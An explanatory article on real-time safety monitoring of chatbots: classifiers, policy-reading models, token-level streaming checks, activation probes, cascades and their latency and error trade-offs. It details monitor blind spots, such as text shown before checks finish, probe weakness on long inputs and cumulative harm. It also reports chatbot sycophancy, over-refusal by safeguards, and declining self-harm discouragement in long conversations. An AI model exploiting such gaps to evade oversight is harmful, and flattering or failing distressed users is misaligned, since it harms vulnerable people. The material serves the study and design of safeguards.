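# Real-time ethical oversight of chatbots: how it works now and how a standard could be set

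## What is real-time oversight of a chatbot?

Real-time oversight of a chatbot means checking a conversation while it is under way, early enough to change what happens. The check may stop a message before anyone reads it, replace a reply with a safer one, show a helpline number on the screen or bring in a person. The operator, meaning the company or body that makes the chatbot available to users, is responsible for this oversight whether or not it built the underlying model. Software does most of the checking because a popular chatbot holds far more conversations at once than staff could read.

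### Communicative AI

Researchers use the term "communicative AI" for what most people call chatbots. In the sense relevant to oversight, it means an AI system whose main function is to converse with people by text or voice. The term comes from communication research, which had long treated computers as channels for messages between people. In *Artificial Intelligence and Communication*, Guzman and Lewis (2019) argued that this view does not fit virtual agents, social bots and language-generating software. Lewis and Simon (2022), in *Why Human-Machine Communication Matters for the Study of Journalism and Artificial Intelligence*, quote the earlier paper's description of these technologies as machines "with which people make meaning instead of through which people make meaning".

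Hancock, Naaman and Levy, in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined the contrasting case, in which a system modifies, augments or generates messages on behalf of a human communicator. For example, a program may polish a job application, which the applicant can then read before sending. Real-time oversight exists because nobody reads a chatbot's reply before the user does, unless the operator has added a check.

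Scholars often draw the boundary more widely. Lewis and Simon count social robots and news-writing software as communicative AI. The media researcher Andreas Hepp wrote of "communicative robots", which an abstract on the University of Bremen's site defines as autonomous systems for "quasi-communication" with humans, including Siri, Alexa and social media bots. Hepp, Loosen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT, LaMDA, and the hype around communicative AI*, then moved the focus from exchanges between one person and one machine to the communication of whole societies. The project page of a related research unit at the DFG, Germany's research funding body, lists three features: automation for communication, a place within digital infrastructures, and close entanglement with human practices. The wider view is useful because a chatbot that gives a million people the same slanted answer has an effect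 that no single conversation reveals. But the narrower sense is more useful here because a real-time check works on individual conversations.

### Training, testing and auditing

Operators and developers have other ways of making a chatbot behave, and it is easy to mistake them for real-time oversight.

Developers first shape a chatbot's behaviour through training. In Constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles, and developers then train it on the results. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a paper on AI agents, calls the outcome "probabilistic rather than deterministic compliance", meaning that the model is likely to follow the principles but nothing stops it when it doesn't. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) adds that training examples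 cover only a sparse sample of the conversations people might have, and that current methods often reduce risk but also make the model refuse harmless requests.

Testing before release means running the system through simulated conversations and deliberate attacks, then deciding whether to ship it. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) places stress tests and scenario simulations in this phase, and live monitoring and periodic audits in the later operation phase. Testing can show how often a chatbot failed in the test conversations, but it can't be used to intervene in a user's conversation after release.

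In an audit, an independent party checks whether the operator has met stated requirements. Auditors work largely from records after the fact, so their findings may improve later rules but come too late to help a user whose conversation went wrong.

Some methods are borderline cases of real-time oversight. An operator usually gives its chatbot standing written instructions, called the system prompt. Ramnauth and colleagues treat prompting as control in advance, because it influences the likely output before the chatbot starts writing, does not intervene during writing and cannot guarantee compliance. *Think Before You Act* proposes inserting governance rules into the model's context at every call, and presents this as runtime governance that people can audit and change without retraining. The rules can certainly be changed, but compliance still depends on the model following the inserted text,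 so the objection to prompts seems to apply here too.

The word "post-hoc" is also confusing. Engineers use it for filters that score a finished draft. Such a filter still works in real time if it runs before the user sees the draft, unlike a nightly scan of yesterday's chats.

### Detect, decide, act, record

All real-time oversight involves four steps: detecting, deciding, acting and recording. The system first turns a message into evidence, usually a score, and compares that evidence with a rule to decide what to do. It then lets the message through, blocks it, changes it, redirects the conversation or escalates. Escalation means passing a flagged conversation to a stricter model, a human reviewer, a crisis service, a parent or the authorities. Finally, the system records what it detected, decided and did, so that somebody can check later. A software component that does this from outside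 the chatbot's own model, and can block, change or redirect a message, is called a guardrail.

*SAFESHIELD* (2026), a design for small language models, offers a concrete route to follow. It has four stages: an input check, intent classification, knowledge retrieval and an output check. Suppose a student types that she failed an exam, has hardly slept for a week and wants to know what she can take for it. (The message, the scores and the handling below are invented for illustration; the order of the stages is *SAFESHIELD*'s.)

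When she presses enter, her message goes to the operator's server, where it goes through an input check before it reaches the chatbot's model. A classifier, a model that scores a message or conversation for a defined kind of harm, rates the risk of self-harm at 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The operator has set the threshold, the score above which the system acts, at 0.7, so the message passes. A second program sorts the message by intent and labels it a health question, which puts it under stricter rules than a chat about football. The system then retrieves some vetted text about sleep before the chatbot's model writes a draft.

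The draft recommends regular bedtimes, then names a prescription sedative and a dose. The output check gives it a medical-advice score above the threshold, so the system discards the draft and requests a new one that leaves out drug doses and suggests asking a pharmacist or doctor. The second draft passes and appears on the student's screen. The system logs both drafts, the scores, the rule that was triggered and the time. The student may notice only a short delay, but Ramnauth and colleagues warn that heavy layering of checks can add latency and annoy users.

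So the loop ran twice, once on the student's words and once on the chatbot's. Products differ in how many of these stages they include, but Ramnauth and colleagues say that industrial practice has converged on layers that include input moderation, routing by intent and monitoring of output.

### Arkin's ethical governor

Checking an action before carrying it out is an older idea in robotics. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) presented a prototype that restricts an armed robot to what the laws of war and the rules of engagement permit. The name alludes to James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe bounds. The ethical governor sits between the part of the robot that proposes an action and the machinery that would execute it. It first tests the proposal against prohibitions, and a single violation suppresses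 the attack. It then checks whether the robot is obligated to use force. If so, it searches for a weapon and release point that keep collateral damage acceptable. In one simulated scenario, a drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery inside its designated kill zone, and its controller proposes to attack. The governor suppresses the attack because a cemetery counts as protected cultural property, and it reports which constraint was responsible.

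Arkin told Robohub that he wanted the architecture to carry over to other fields, and health care came next. In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted it for a robot that sits in on conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers. The disease can leave a patient's face blank, which makes their feelings hard to read and strains the relationship. The robot follows six rules, which cover yelling, foul language, interrupting, withdrawn silence, leaving the session early and physical safety. This governor monitors what the humans do, whereas a chatbot guardrail also has to check the chatbot's own words. Still, the move from weapons to conversation exposed most of the difficulties that chatbot operators now face.

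The weapons governor had a safe default. When in doubt, it kept the drone from firing and let it fly on. Conversation has no equivalent, because silence or a canned refusal also sends a message. Ramnauth and colleagues point out that if a reply misses the urgency of a situation, a person in distress may find it dismissive and become more anxious. Shim and Arkin therefore replaced the single permission to fire with a set of possible interventions. The wording matters too. IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Could Act as Ethical Mediators Between Patients and Caregivers* describes a less accusatory phrasing for the robot's attempts to calm people down.

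Evidence is the other big difficulty. Whether a sentence is cruel depends on who says it to whom, and after what, which is harder to establish than whether a target stands near a cemetery. Shim and Arkin chose signals that a robot could detect systematically, such as loudness, and conceded that machines had trouble picking up slight changes in nuance between sentences. Language models have eased this problem, but Ramnauth and colleagues still list nuanced harm among the gaps in current classifiers.

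Ramnauth and colleagues' own proposal, the Grounded Observer, uses the governor's basic layout but checks the state of the conversation. One model proposes a reply, and an observer model evaluates it against constraints that people have written separately. The observer can filter the reply, have it regenerated or redirect the conversation. If the conversation is in state *s*, the next state depends on the chatbot's next utterance *a*, the user's reaction and chance. An ordinary filter checks whether *a* is acceptable, whereas the Grounded Observer is meant to keep *s* within a set of acceptable states throughout the conversation. Ramnauth and colleagues used versions of it for small talk, autism therapy at home and de-escalation in schools. They do not claim a formal guarantee, because software can only estimate the state of a conversation and social norms are hard to define exactly.

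### What makes oversight ethical

Oversight is ethical when its purpose is to protect the people a conversation can hurt, even where no law forbids what the chatbot said. For example, a chatbot that tells a lonely user every evening that her friends don't really understand her could hurt her without breaching anyone's security or, in many places, probably breaking any law. Much of the checking that operators do has other purposes. Security checks protect a system and its owner, for instance from a user who wants to extract confidential data, and legal checks keep the operator from breaking a rule. One piece of software may serve all of these purposes, and US state laws on companion chatbots, which can sustain a relationship over several conversations, now address some of the same harms as ethical oversight.

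Six harms come up often: encouraging self-harm, deception about being human, manipulation, fostering dependence, unqualified professional advice and discrimination. A checker needs much more of the record for some of these than for others.

A single message can be enough to identify blatant cases, such as an instruction to self-harm, an outright claim to be a real person, a slur, or a drug dose from a chatbot that shouldn't give one. But even self-harm cases can develop slowly. Ramnauth and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot that is instructed to recommend professional help but fails to do so consistently when the signs of risk build up over several turns. The student's 0.15 might be the first of ten such scores, none of them near the threshold. Advice can also drift gradually from sympathy towards something like a diagnosis.

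Dependence rarely shows in a single message. "I'm always here for you" may comfort a user on a bad night but become a problem if the chatbot says it 200 nights in a row. Manipulation can also be hard to see in one message, because flattery or pressure that looks trivial there can work through repetition.

Discrimination may be invisible even in a complete conversation. A reply can be polite, accurate and still worse than the one another user received to the same question, and only a comparison across users would reveal it. Kandikatla and Radeljić mention a parallel in medicine, where imaging models trained mostly on light-skinned patients performed worse on lesions on darker skin, which nobody could have learned from one patient's result. A real-time check on a single conversation is therefore the wrong way to detect discrimination, apart from open insults.

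Somebody also has to translate norms into criteria that a program can evaluate. Ramnauth and colleagues give "be empathetic" and "do not escalate conflict" as examples of norms that people understand but software cannot apply as they stand. The criterion is always a stand-in. For example, Shim and Arkin counted foul words to detect anger, but people also swear when they are delighted.

### False positives, missed cases and base rates

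Any such stand-in will sometimes flag a harmless message or conversation (a false positive) or fail to flag a harmful or at-risk one (a missed case). For a given classifier, raising the threshold for flagging reduces false positives but increases missed cases.

A system can also raise too many alerts and still miss most of the cases it should catch. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite the Epic Sepsis Model, an algorithm that many hospitals used to warn of sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of admissions but missed 67% of the patients who had the condition.

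Improving the evidence helps more than moving the threshold. Shim and Arkin's robot measures a patient's average loudness in the first minutes of a session, then counts the patient as yelling only when they exceed that level by a set margin for a set time. The seat sensor also has a time limit, since a patient who shifts position can look absent for a moment. Both methods reduce false alarms but slow the response.

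Researchers often combine the two kinds of error into one number, the F1 score, which gives equal weight to precision (the share of flags that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that the system catches). *Lattice* (2026), a method that automatically builds guardrails for conversational agents, reached an F1 of 93% at the end of construction and 91% on conversations it had not seen. Those scores are good, but they come from English-language conversations in one dataset. An operator cannot use them to predict how many future flags will be correct, because that also depends on the base rate, the share of all conversations that contain the problem.

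*Lattice* uses the example of a customer-service chatbot with 100,000 conversations a day. Suppose, for the arithmetic, that one conversation in a thousand involves a user at risk, and that the classifier catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At risk (100) | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless (99,900) | 999 | 98,901 |

The system raises 1,089 alarms, of which 90, about one in twelve, are real. Its F1 on this traffic is 15%. On a test set with 1,000 at-risk and 1,000 harmless conversations, the same classifier has an F1 of 94%. The difference comes entirely from the base rate, the share of conversations that are at-risk. An accuracy figure for a guardrail is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of conversations it was measured on.

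Whether one real alarm in twelve is acceptable depends on what the alarm triggers. Showing 999 people a day a helpline number they didn't need does little harm, but the same error rate is intolerable if each alarm sends police to someone's home. *Lattice* describes its equal weighting of the two errors as a balanced default, but for self-harm it is hard to see why they should weigh the same. An operator can use one score with two thresholds, a low one for showing the helpline number and a much higher one for calling anyone.

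## How does software check messages as they are written?

Operators have about half a dozen ways to produce the scores in the student's example. The simplest uses a list of words. At the other extreme, software reads the numbers inside the chatbot's model while the model is writing.

A chatbot writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and most products show them to the user as they arrive. A check that waits for the finished reply, like the output check in the student's example, has the most text to work with. But at 60 tokens a second, the user would wait ten seconds to see any of a 600-token answer, so much of the engineering described below is for judging unfinished text.

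### Keyword rules

A keyword rule checks whether a text matches any entry in a list of words or patterns. It adds almost no delay, and it is the most transparent of the mechanisms because anyone can read the list to find out why a message matched.

But the rule ignores meaning. It would flag a programmer's question about how to kill a frozen process but miss the student's message, which contains no word that would be on such a list. *Lattice* tested a list with entries such as "suicide", "violence" and "abuse", and found that 95% of the list's flags were correct but that it caught only 32% of the harmful conversations. Half of the test conversations were harmful, so the share of correct flags would be lower on ordinary traffic, where fewer conversations are harmful. Keyword rules work best for things with a fixed form, such as card numbers.

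### Trained classifiers

To build a classifier, a developer collects thousands of messages, labels them safe or unsafe under a policy, and trains a model until its outputs match the labels. The classifier is never given the policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the classifier has to infer it from similarities among the examples. The classifier runs quickly and uses little compute, but when the policy changes, the developer has to label messages again and retrain it.

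Meta's Llama Guard (2023) was an early open classifier of this kind for chatbots, and Meta has since replaced it several times. Llama Guard 4 came out on April 29, 2025, according to Hugging Face (2025), a site that hosts AI models. NVIDIA's reference page for the model, *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, describes a text and image classifier with 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The model labels content "safe" or "unsafe" and lists the categories that unsafe content violates.

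Newer versions of Llama Guard aren't always better. Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports a lower average F1 on English user messages for Llama Guard 4 (75.9) than for Llama Guard 3 (79.4). Other developers now offer alternatives, including Qwen3Guard, the team's own classifier. It adds a third label, "controversial", for content that some services would allow and others wouldn't. To find it, the team trained one strict and one lenient model and applied the label where the two disagreed. An operator can treat controversial content as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode).

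Qwen3Guard's scores depend heavily on the mode. The largest model scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on one set of user messages. On another set, whose labels followed a more permissive policy, it scored 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode. Its reported average of 90.0 uses whichever mode did better on each set, but an operator has to pick a mode before the messages arrive. With either mode fixed, the average is about 86, slightly below the 87.0 of a rival called PolyGuard.

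A classifier that checks the user's message can stop a bad reply before the model starts writing, but it can only predict the reply, and many worrying questions get good answers. The Qwen Team suggests that this is why safety datasets disagree more about user messages than about replies: some allow borderline questions on the assumption that the model will answer well, while others block them.

A classifier that sees only the reply can misjudge it, because the meaning may depend on the question. "Yes, that would be enough" is fine after a question about flour but alarming after one about tablets. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, addressed this by replacing separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier". It scores the user's message first, then scores the reply in batches of tokens,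 together with the message. It cost about 50% more to run than the old pair, mainly because a larger model had to read the reply as well.

Some small classifiers can't process a long message all at once. Prompt Guard, a Meta model that looks for attempts to override a chatbot's instructions, reads 512 tokens at a time. Meta recommends splitting longer texts into segments and scanning them in parallel. This keeps the delay short, but each score is based on only one segment. Detecting harm that builds up over many messages requires checking the whole conversation.

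### Models that apply a written policy

In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download and run. Each model takes a written policy and the content to judge, which can be a user's message, a reply or a full chat. It writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict.

Suppose the operator of the student's chatbot writes this policy: "Flag any reply that names a dose of a prescription drug. Do not flag general information about what a drug is for." The first draft names a sedative and a dose, so it should be flagged. If the operator later decides to allow replies that repeat the dose printed on a user's own prescription, it adds a sentence to the policy, and the change applies from the next message. A conventional classifier would need retraining to make the same change. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this design "bring-your-own-policy".

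OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) notes that even experienced teams struggle to turn safety goals into precise rules, and offers ready-made policies that developers can adapt. These cover violent content, sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. Two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, advised on them. Nearly all of this is material that a reader could identify on the screen. Everyone.ai has also written a first policy on exclusivity and overreliance, which comes closer to addressing dependence.

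The main drawback is delay, because the model has to write out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI recommends the approach where speed matters less than the quality of the labels. Internally, it uses a related tool called Safety Reasoner, and sometimes sends the reply while the check is still running, so that the system can intervene afterwards. This avoids delaying the reply, but the user may read content before the check flags it.

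The verdicts also contain many errors. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test that counted an item as correct only if the model classified it correctly under several policies at once. The larger model got 46.3% of items right, the smaller one 43.6% and Safety Reasoner 52.2%. Scoring each policy separately would have given higher figures. OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform the policy-reading models.

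OpenAI warns that the written reasoning can contain invented material, including policy language that nobody supplied. A log of this reasoning may help an operator find a badly worded rule, but it isn't a reliable record of why a user's message was blocked.

### Dialogue rules

A service needs instructions for what to do with a classifier's results. NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers write these instructions as "rails". *Lattice* groups it with rule-based systems that offer programmable rails, dialogue flows and policies for particular subjects.

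A sample configuration from NVIDIA checks the user's message for content safety and topic, and checks the reply for content safety. Each check calls a separate classifier with 8 billion parameters. A dialogue rule can then determine the next step. For example, a bank could answer any request for legal advice with a prepared sentence and a link to its complaints page, without any text from the chatbot's model.

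A dialogue rule takes a message and its label and returns the next move in the conversation. The rule takes almost no time to run, but the classifier that supplies the label takes longer. The advantage is predictability, since a person wrote the answer and a lawyer or a nurse could have approved it. The weakness is that a rule does nothing in situations its writers didn't anticipate. And if the classifier mistakes a question about grief for one about inheritance, the rule delivers the wrong prepared sentence every time.

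This also makes it hard to say how good NeMo is. It caught 93% of the harmful conversations in the *Lattice* comparison, but the version tested ran on a small OpenAI model, so the result probably reflects the model as much as the toolkit.

### Checking a reply token by token

An operator can run an ordinary classifier on a reply as it is being written, but the classifier then processes much of the same text repeatedly. Qwen Team simulated this by resubmitting the whole reply so far after every 32 tokens. A reply of 640 tokens needs 20 checks, the first on 32 tokens, the second on 64, and so on up to 640. The classifier processes 6,720 tokens in total, more than ten times the length of the reply, and doubling the reply's length roughly quadruples that total. Storing intermediate results between checks, as Anthropic does, avoids much of the repetition.

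The streaming version of Qwen3Guard is a language model with two small classification layers, or heads, on top. One head classifies the user's message after its last token. The other classifies the reply after every new token, returning a label (safe, controversial or unsafe) and a category of harm. The model processes each token only once, so its running time grows roughly in proportion to the length of the reply.

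To train such a model, the developers need to know where in a reply the harm begins, whereas existing labels usually cover the reply as a whole. Qwen Team worked out the starting points automatically:

1. They cut a harmful reply off after a given token and had several language models continue it.
2. If at least 85% of the continuations turned out unsafe or controversial, they marked that token as a candidate.
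3. A large model then judged the text up to that token, without guessing what might follow.
4. The first token to meet both conditions became the boundary, and everything from there on took the harmful label.

The third step is needed because language models sometimes continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. Without this step, the training data would label the opening itself as harmful.

The system flags a reply only when two consecutive tokens look risky, so that one odd word does not end a harmless answer. Because it works with partial text, it scores about two points of F1 lower on average than the version that reads complete replies. In almost 86% of 813 replies, the first flag fell within the sentence that human annotators had marked as the start of the harm. The team had removed replies on which annotators disagreed, so this figure describes the clearer cases. For replies that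 included the chatbot's written-out reasoning, which tends to be long and messy, the system found the unsafe content within the first 128 tokens about two thirds of the time.

Newer work tries to remove the boundary. *NExT-Guard* (2026) proposes a streaming check that needs no token-level labels. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) presents StreamGuard, which forecasts where a reply is heading. Its developers use a Qwen3Guard model to score possible continuations. Forecasting could stop a reply before the harmful part is written, but it could also stop a reply that would have turned out fine, the mistake that Qwen Team's third step was meant to prevent.

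### How much text gets through before the reply stops

Even a perfect classifier takes time to run. Suppose a chatbot writes 60 tokens a second and the system checks the reply after every 20 tokens. If each check takes 0.1 second, the chatbot writes another 6 tokens before the check finishes.

The worst case is an offending token that arrives just after a check. Suppose a check covers everything up to token 100, and token 101 is the offending one. The next check starts at token 120, and by the time that check finishes, the chatbot has reached token 126. If the product shows each token as soon as it is generated, the user can already see the offending token and the 25 after it, perhaps 20 words in all.

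The operator can prevent this by holding back the latest 26 tokens. When the chatbot reaches token 126, the screen shows only the first 100, and the reply stops there. Holding back tokens delays the first word by 26 ÷ 60, or about 0.43 second. After that the text appears at normal speed, so the delay happens once per reply rather than at every check.

In general, if the chatbot writes *r* tokens a second, the system checks every *c* tokens and each check takes *t* seconds, the operator has to hold back *c* + *rt* tokens, which delays the text by *c/r* + *t* seconds. More frequent checks reduce *c/r* but not *t*. Checking after every token would cut the delay to about 0.12 seconds, but the system would have to start 60 checks a second and keep about six running at once.

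The calculation assumes that the check detects the problem at the first opportunity. A rule that requires two risky tokens in a row needs at least one more token. Harm also often depends on a whole sentence rather than a single token. For example, "You should take" is harmless until the chatbot names the drug. An operator that wants to withhold the whole sentence has to hold back more text.

Actual products can be much further from the ideal. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, NeMo Guardrails by default checks a streamed reply in chunks of 200 tokens, carries over 50 tokens from the previous chunk for context, and sends text to the user before checking it. With the speeds in the example, an offending token at the start of a chunk would be on the screen with 205 others before the reply stopped. Developers can run the check first instead, but the first words would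 then take about 3.4 seconds to appear unless the developer also chose smaller chunks. An operator that keeps the default gets faster replies, but the check mostly happens after the user has read the text.

### Probes inside the model

While a chatbot's model processes a token, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. They carry information about what the text means, because the model uses them to choose the next word. A probe is a tiny classifier that takes these numbers as its input. In the simplest form, a linear probe, the score for a token is

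*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*),

where *x* is the list of activations, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

Probes are attractive because they need little extra computation. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only one multiplication and one addition for each number in them. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a mid-sized open model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe therefore needs roughly one 20,000th of the computation, and it adds practically no delay.

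Single tokens can give misleading scores, so developers smooth the scores. One method keeps a running average in which each new score counts for half. In an invented example with a threshold of 5, a harmless text produces the raw scores 0, 8, 0 and 0. The averages are 0, 4, 2 and 1, so the system isn't triggered. Two 8s in a row would give averages of 4 and then 6, which would trigger it. This method has much the same effect as Qwen3Guard's two-token rule.

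Training a probe also requires deciding where the harm begins, and Anthropic handles this differently from Qwen Team. If two conversations share the same harmless opening but only one later turns harmful, a probe trained with equal weight on every token learns to score the opening at about one half, because half of such openings are labelled harmful. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight each token's error by how harmful the probe currently rates the text at that token. A harmless opening gets a low score and hardly counts, while a confident alarm in a harmless conversation gets a high weight and a heavy penalty, which makes sense because one flag is enough to end a reply.

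Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the probes now used in Google's public chatbot. Their best probes made about as few errors as a check by a full language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. But probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. Averaging over a long document can hide a short harmful passage, so the team designed probes that pick out the highest-scoring part of a text. Training on long inputs also helped, but cost more than ten times as much.

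A probe returns a number without giving reasons. It also depends on the model whose activations it reads, so a developer that replaces the model should expect to train a new probe. The evidence for probes comes mainly from security. Anthropic's evidence concerns weapons, while Google's main experiments concerned requests for help with cyberattacks and covered users' messages but not replies. Even within security, Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than its separate classifiers did. It is much less certain how well a probe would detect despair in a user's message, or a chatbot's attempt to make someone feel guilty for leaving.

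### Cascades

A cascade combines two checks. The first uses little computing power and screens all traffic, but it makes too many mistakes to act alone. The second is more accurate but uses too much computing power to run on everything, so it examines only what the first has flagged.

With a cascade, the first threshold only has to select messages for a second check. The operator could send everything that scores above 0.1 for self-harm to a stronger model, including the student's message, which scored 0.15. Most of those messages would be harmless, but a false positive at this stage uses only a little extra computing, and the user never notices it. The stronger model would then classify the student's message as a reason for concern or not.

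The second check cannot catch harmful messages that the first one misses, because it never receives them. If the first check catches 95% of harmful messages and the second catches 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. Developers therefore tune the first check to miss as few harmful messages as possible, even if it also flags many harmless ones.

In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange it checks, the first stage costs 0.33 per exchange and the second averages 0.1 across all exchanges, so the first stage accounts for 77% of the total cost. Improving the second stage would have saved little, so the team used a probe as a cheaper first stage.

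In the resulting system, a probe monitors every exchange with Claude and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 0.55 and the classifier's at 0.45. The combination works better than either part alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. For a month from December 2025, the company ran the system on live traffic in "shadow" mode, recording its decisions without enforcing them. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

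| Anthropic's system | Relative computing cost | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier, but only part of that saving comes from cascading. The cascade of two classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Newer models and better engineering alone made the second stage three times more efficient, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8. The probe then cut compute by a further factor of eight.

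How far refusals fell also depends on which earlier figure is used. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured that 0.38% as an increase in refusals over 5,000 conversations, which is about 19 conversations, and also reported 23.7% more computing. But the newer paper's own figure for the older type of system on live traffic is 0.073%. Compared with that, refusals fell by about a third. The system that needs the least computing refuses slightly more than the cascade before it. All of these figures count every refusal, justified or not, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of queries that the system wrongly refuses. It doesn't measure how many harmful queries got through.

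Other companies arrange the stages differently. Kramár and colleagues give the probe two thresholds. The system passes messages that score below the lower one, immediately flags those above the higher one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. About 8% of messages went to the language model, and the combination made fewer errors than either part alone, although the margin of error was wide. OpenAI uses small classifiers to find content about biology or self-harm, which Safety Reasoner then examines. In some recent launches, safety reasoning took up as much as 16% of all computing power, so a cascade can still require a lot of computing.

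Cascades also make delay harder to calculate, because most replies wait only for the fast check, while those it flags wait for both. If the second check takes half a second, the chatbot in the earlier example writes another 30 tokens in the meantime. Holding back that much text for everyone would slow down every conversation. It is better to pause the display only when the first check raises a flag, so that only users whose replies fall in the uncertain 5 or 10% notice a delay.

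### Inside the model, beside it or with a supplier

Operators often choose a mechanism for its speed or price, but where the check runs also decides who controls the policy.

| Location of the check | Added delay | Who controls the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the chatbot's model, as a probe | Almost none | Whoever trains the probe, usually the model's developer |
| Beside it, on the operator's own servers | One run of a second model | The operator, if the second model takes a written policy; otherwise largely the classifier's developer |
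| With an outside supplier | One run of a second model, plus a trip across the network | The supplier defines the harms; the operator decides what to do with the scores |

A probe needs access to the model's activations, which a company has if it runs an open model on its own machines. That company could train a probe to enforce its own policy. Companies that rent a model over the internet normally receive only text, so any probe in the system belongs to the model's developer and applies that developer's definition of harm.

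A downloaded classifier that runs beside the model comes with definitions written by its developer, which limits the operator's control. Qwen3Guard's categories include suicide and self-harm, copyright violation and "politically sensitive topics", which Qwen Team define as deliberate falsehoods about governments, historical events or public figures. The categories don't include emotional dependence. An operator can choose between strict and loose mode, ignore a category or retrain the classifier at some expense. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator writes the definitions and is responsible for their quality.

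An operator that uses an outside supplier doesn't have to run a classifier itself. OpenAI's Moderation API, for example, scores text under policies that OpenAI has defined. The operator can set its own thresholds, but it has to send conversations outside its servers, which is a privacy concern when users discuss their health. The supplier's updates can also change how many people are flagged. If a new version of the classifier gives slightly higher scores, a threshold of 0.7 flags more people than before, even though the operator has changed nothing.

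Many services will have checks in more than one place, and all of their policies will apply. An operator that rents a model can add a stricter check, but it can't loosen the one built into the model.

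## How can oversight catch harm that builds up over many messages?

Most of the checks described so far judge one message at a time, or one message together with its reply. They would miss a chatbot that tells a lonely user every evening that her friends don't really understand her, because each reply might score only 0.2 for manipulation, below a threshold of 0.8. To catch the pattern, an operator has to keep some record of earlier messages and decide how much they should count.

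### How harmless messages add up

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a philosophical framework for chatbots that simulate care, argues that a user who is becoming dependent on a chatbot usually feels that things are going well. She therefore sees no problem to report, and no single exchange marks the point where the harm began. Reassurance can also cause harm gradually. It calms an anxious user for a while, but she needs more of it each time, and a chatbot that is always available can keep providing it without limit.

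The evidence on dependence comes largely from users' own accounts. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes ChatGPT users who felt emotionally dependent on the chatbot's approval, and some compared this dependence to an addiction. One anxious user complained that ChatGPT supplied illness statistics on request, which may well have been accurate, and left them stuck in a cycle of worry. Such accounts can't show how common dependence is or whether the chatbot caused it.

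Constant agreement from a chatbot, which researchers call sycophancy, can lead a user to a false belief even if everything the chatbot says is true. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. Even this user could become very confident of something false when talking to a sycophantic chatbot. The effect persisted when the chatbot could not invent false claims, and when the user knew that it might be sycophantic. For example, a chatbot could mention three facts that support a user's suspicion and leave out twenty against it, and a fact-checker would pass every reply. Because the study is a simulation, it shows that careful reasoning may not protect a user, but it does not measure how often real users are misled.

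### What the long-conversation studies measured

In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) used real chat logs from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them close to 20 messages long. For each user message in a stretch, they gave a model the real history up to that point and had it write the next reply. A second model scored the reply for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. They never added the new replies to the history, so every model tested responded to the same conversation.

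To measure the effect of length, the team added earlier messages from the same conversation before the stretch being tested. With 350 extra messages, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Some of this could be imitation, since a model with many bad replies in its history may write another. The team therefore estimated the effect of length separately from the amount of similar behaviour in earlier replies. An extra 100 messages still raised delusion-related behaviour by about 4 percentage points and relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings, by about 6. It lowered discouragement of harm by about 4 points and had no clear effect on sycophancy.

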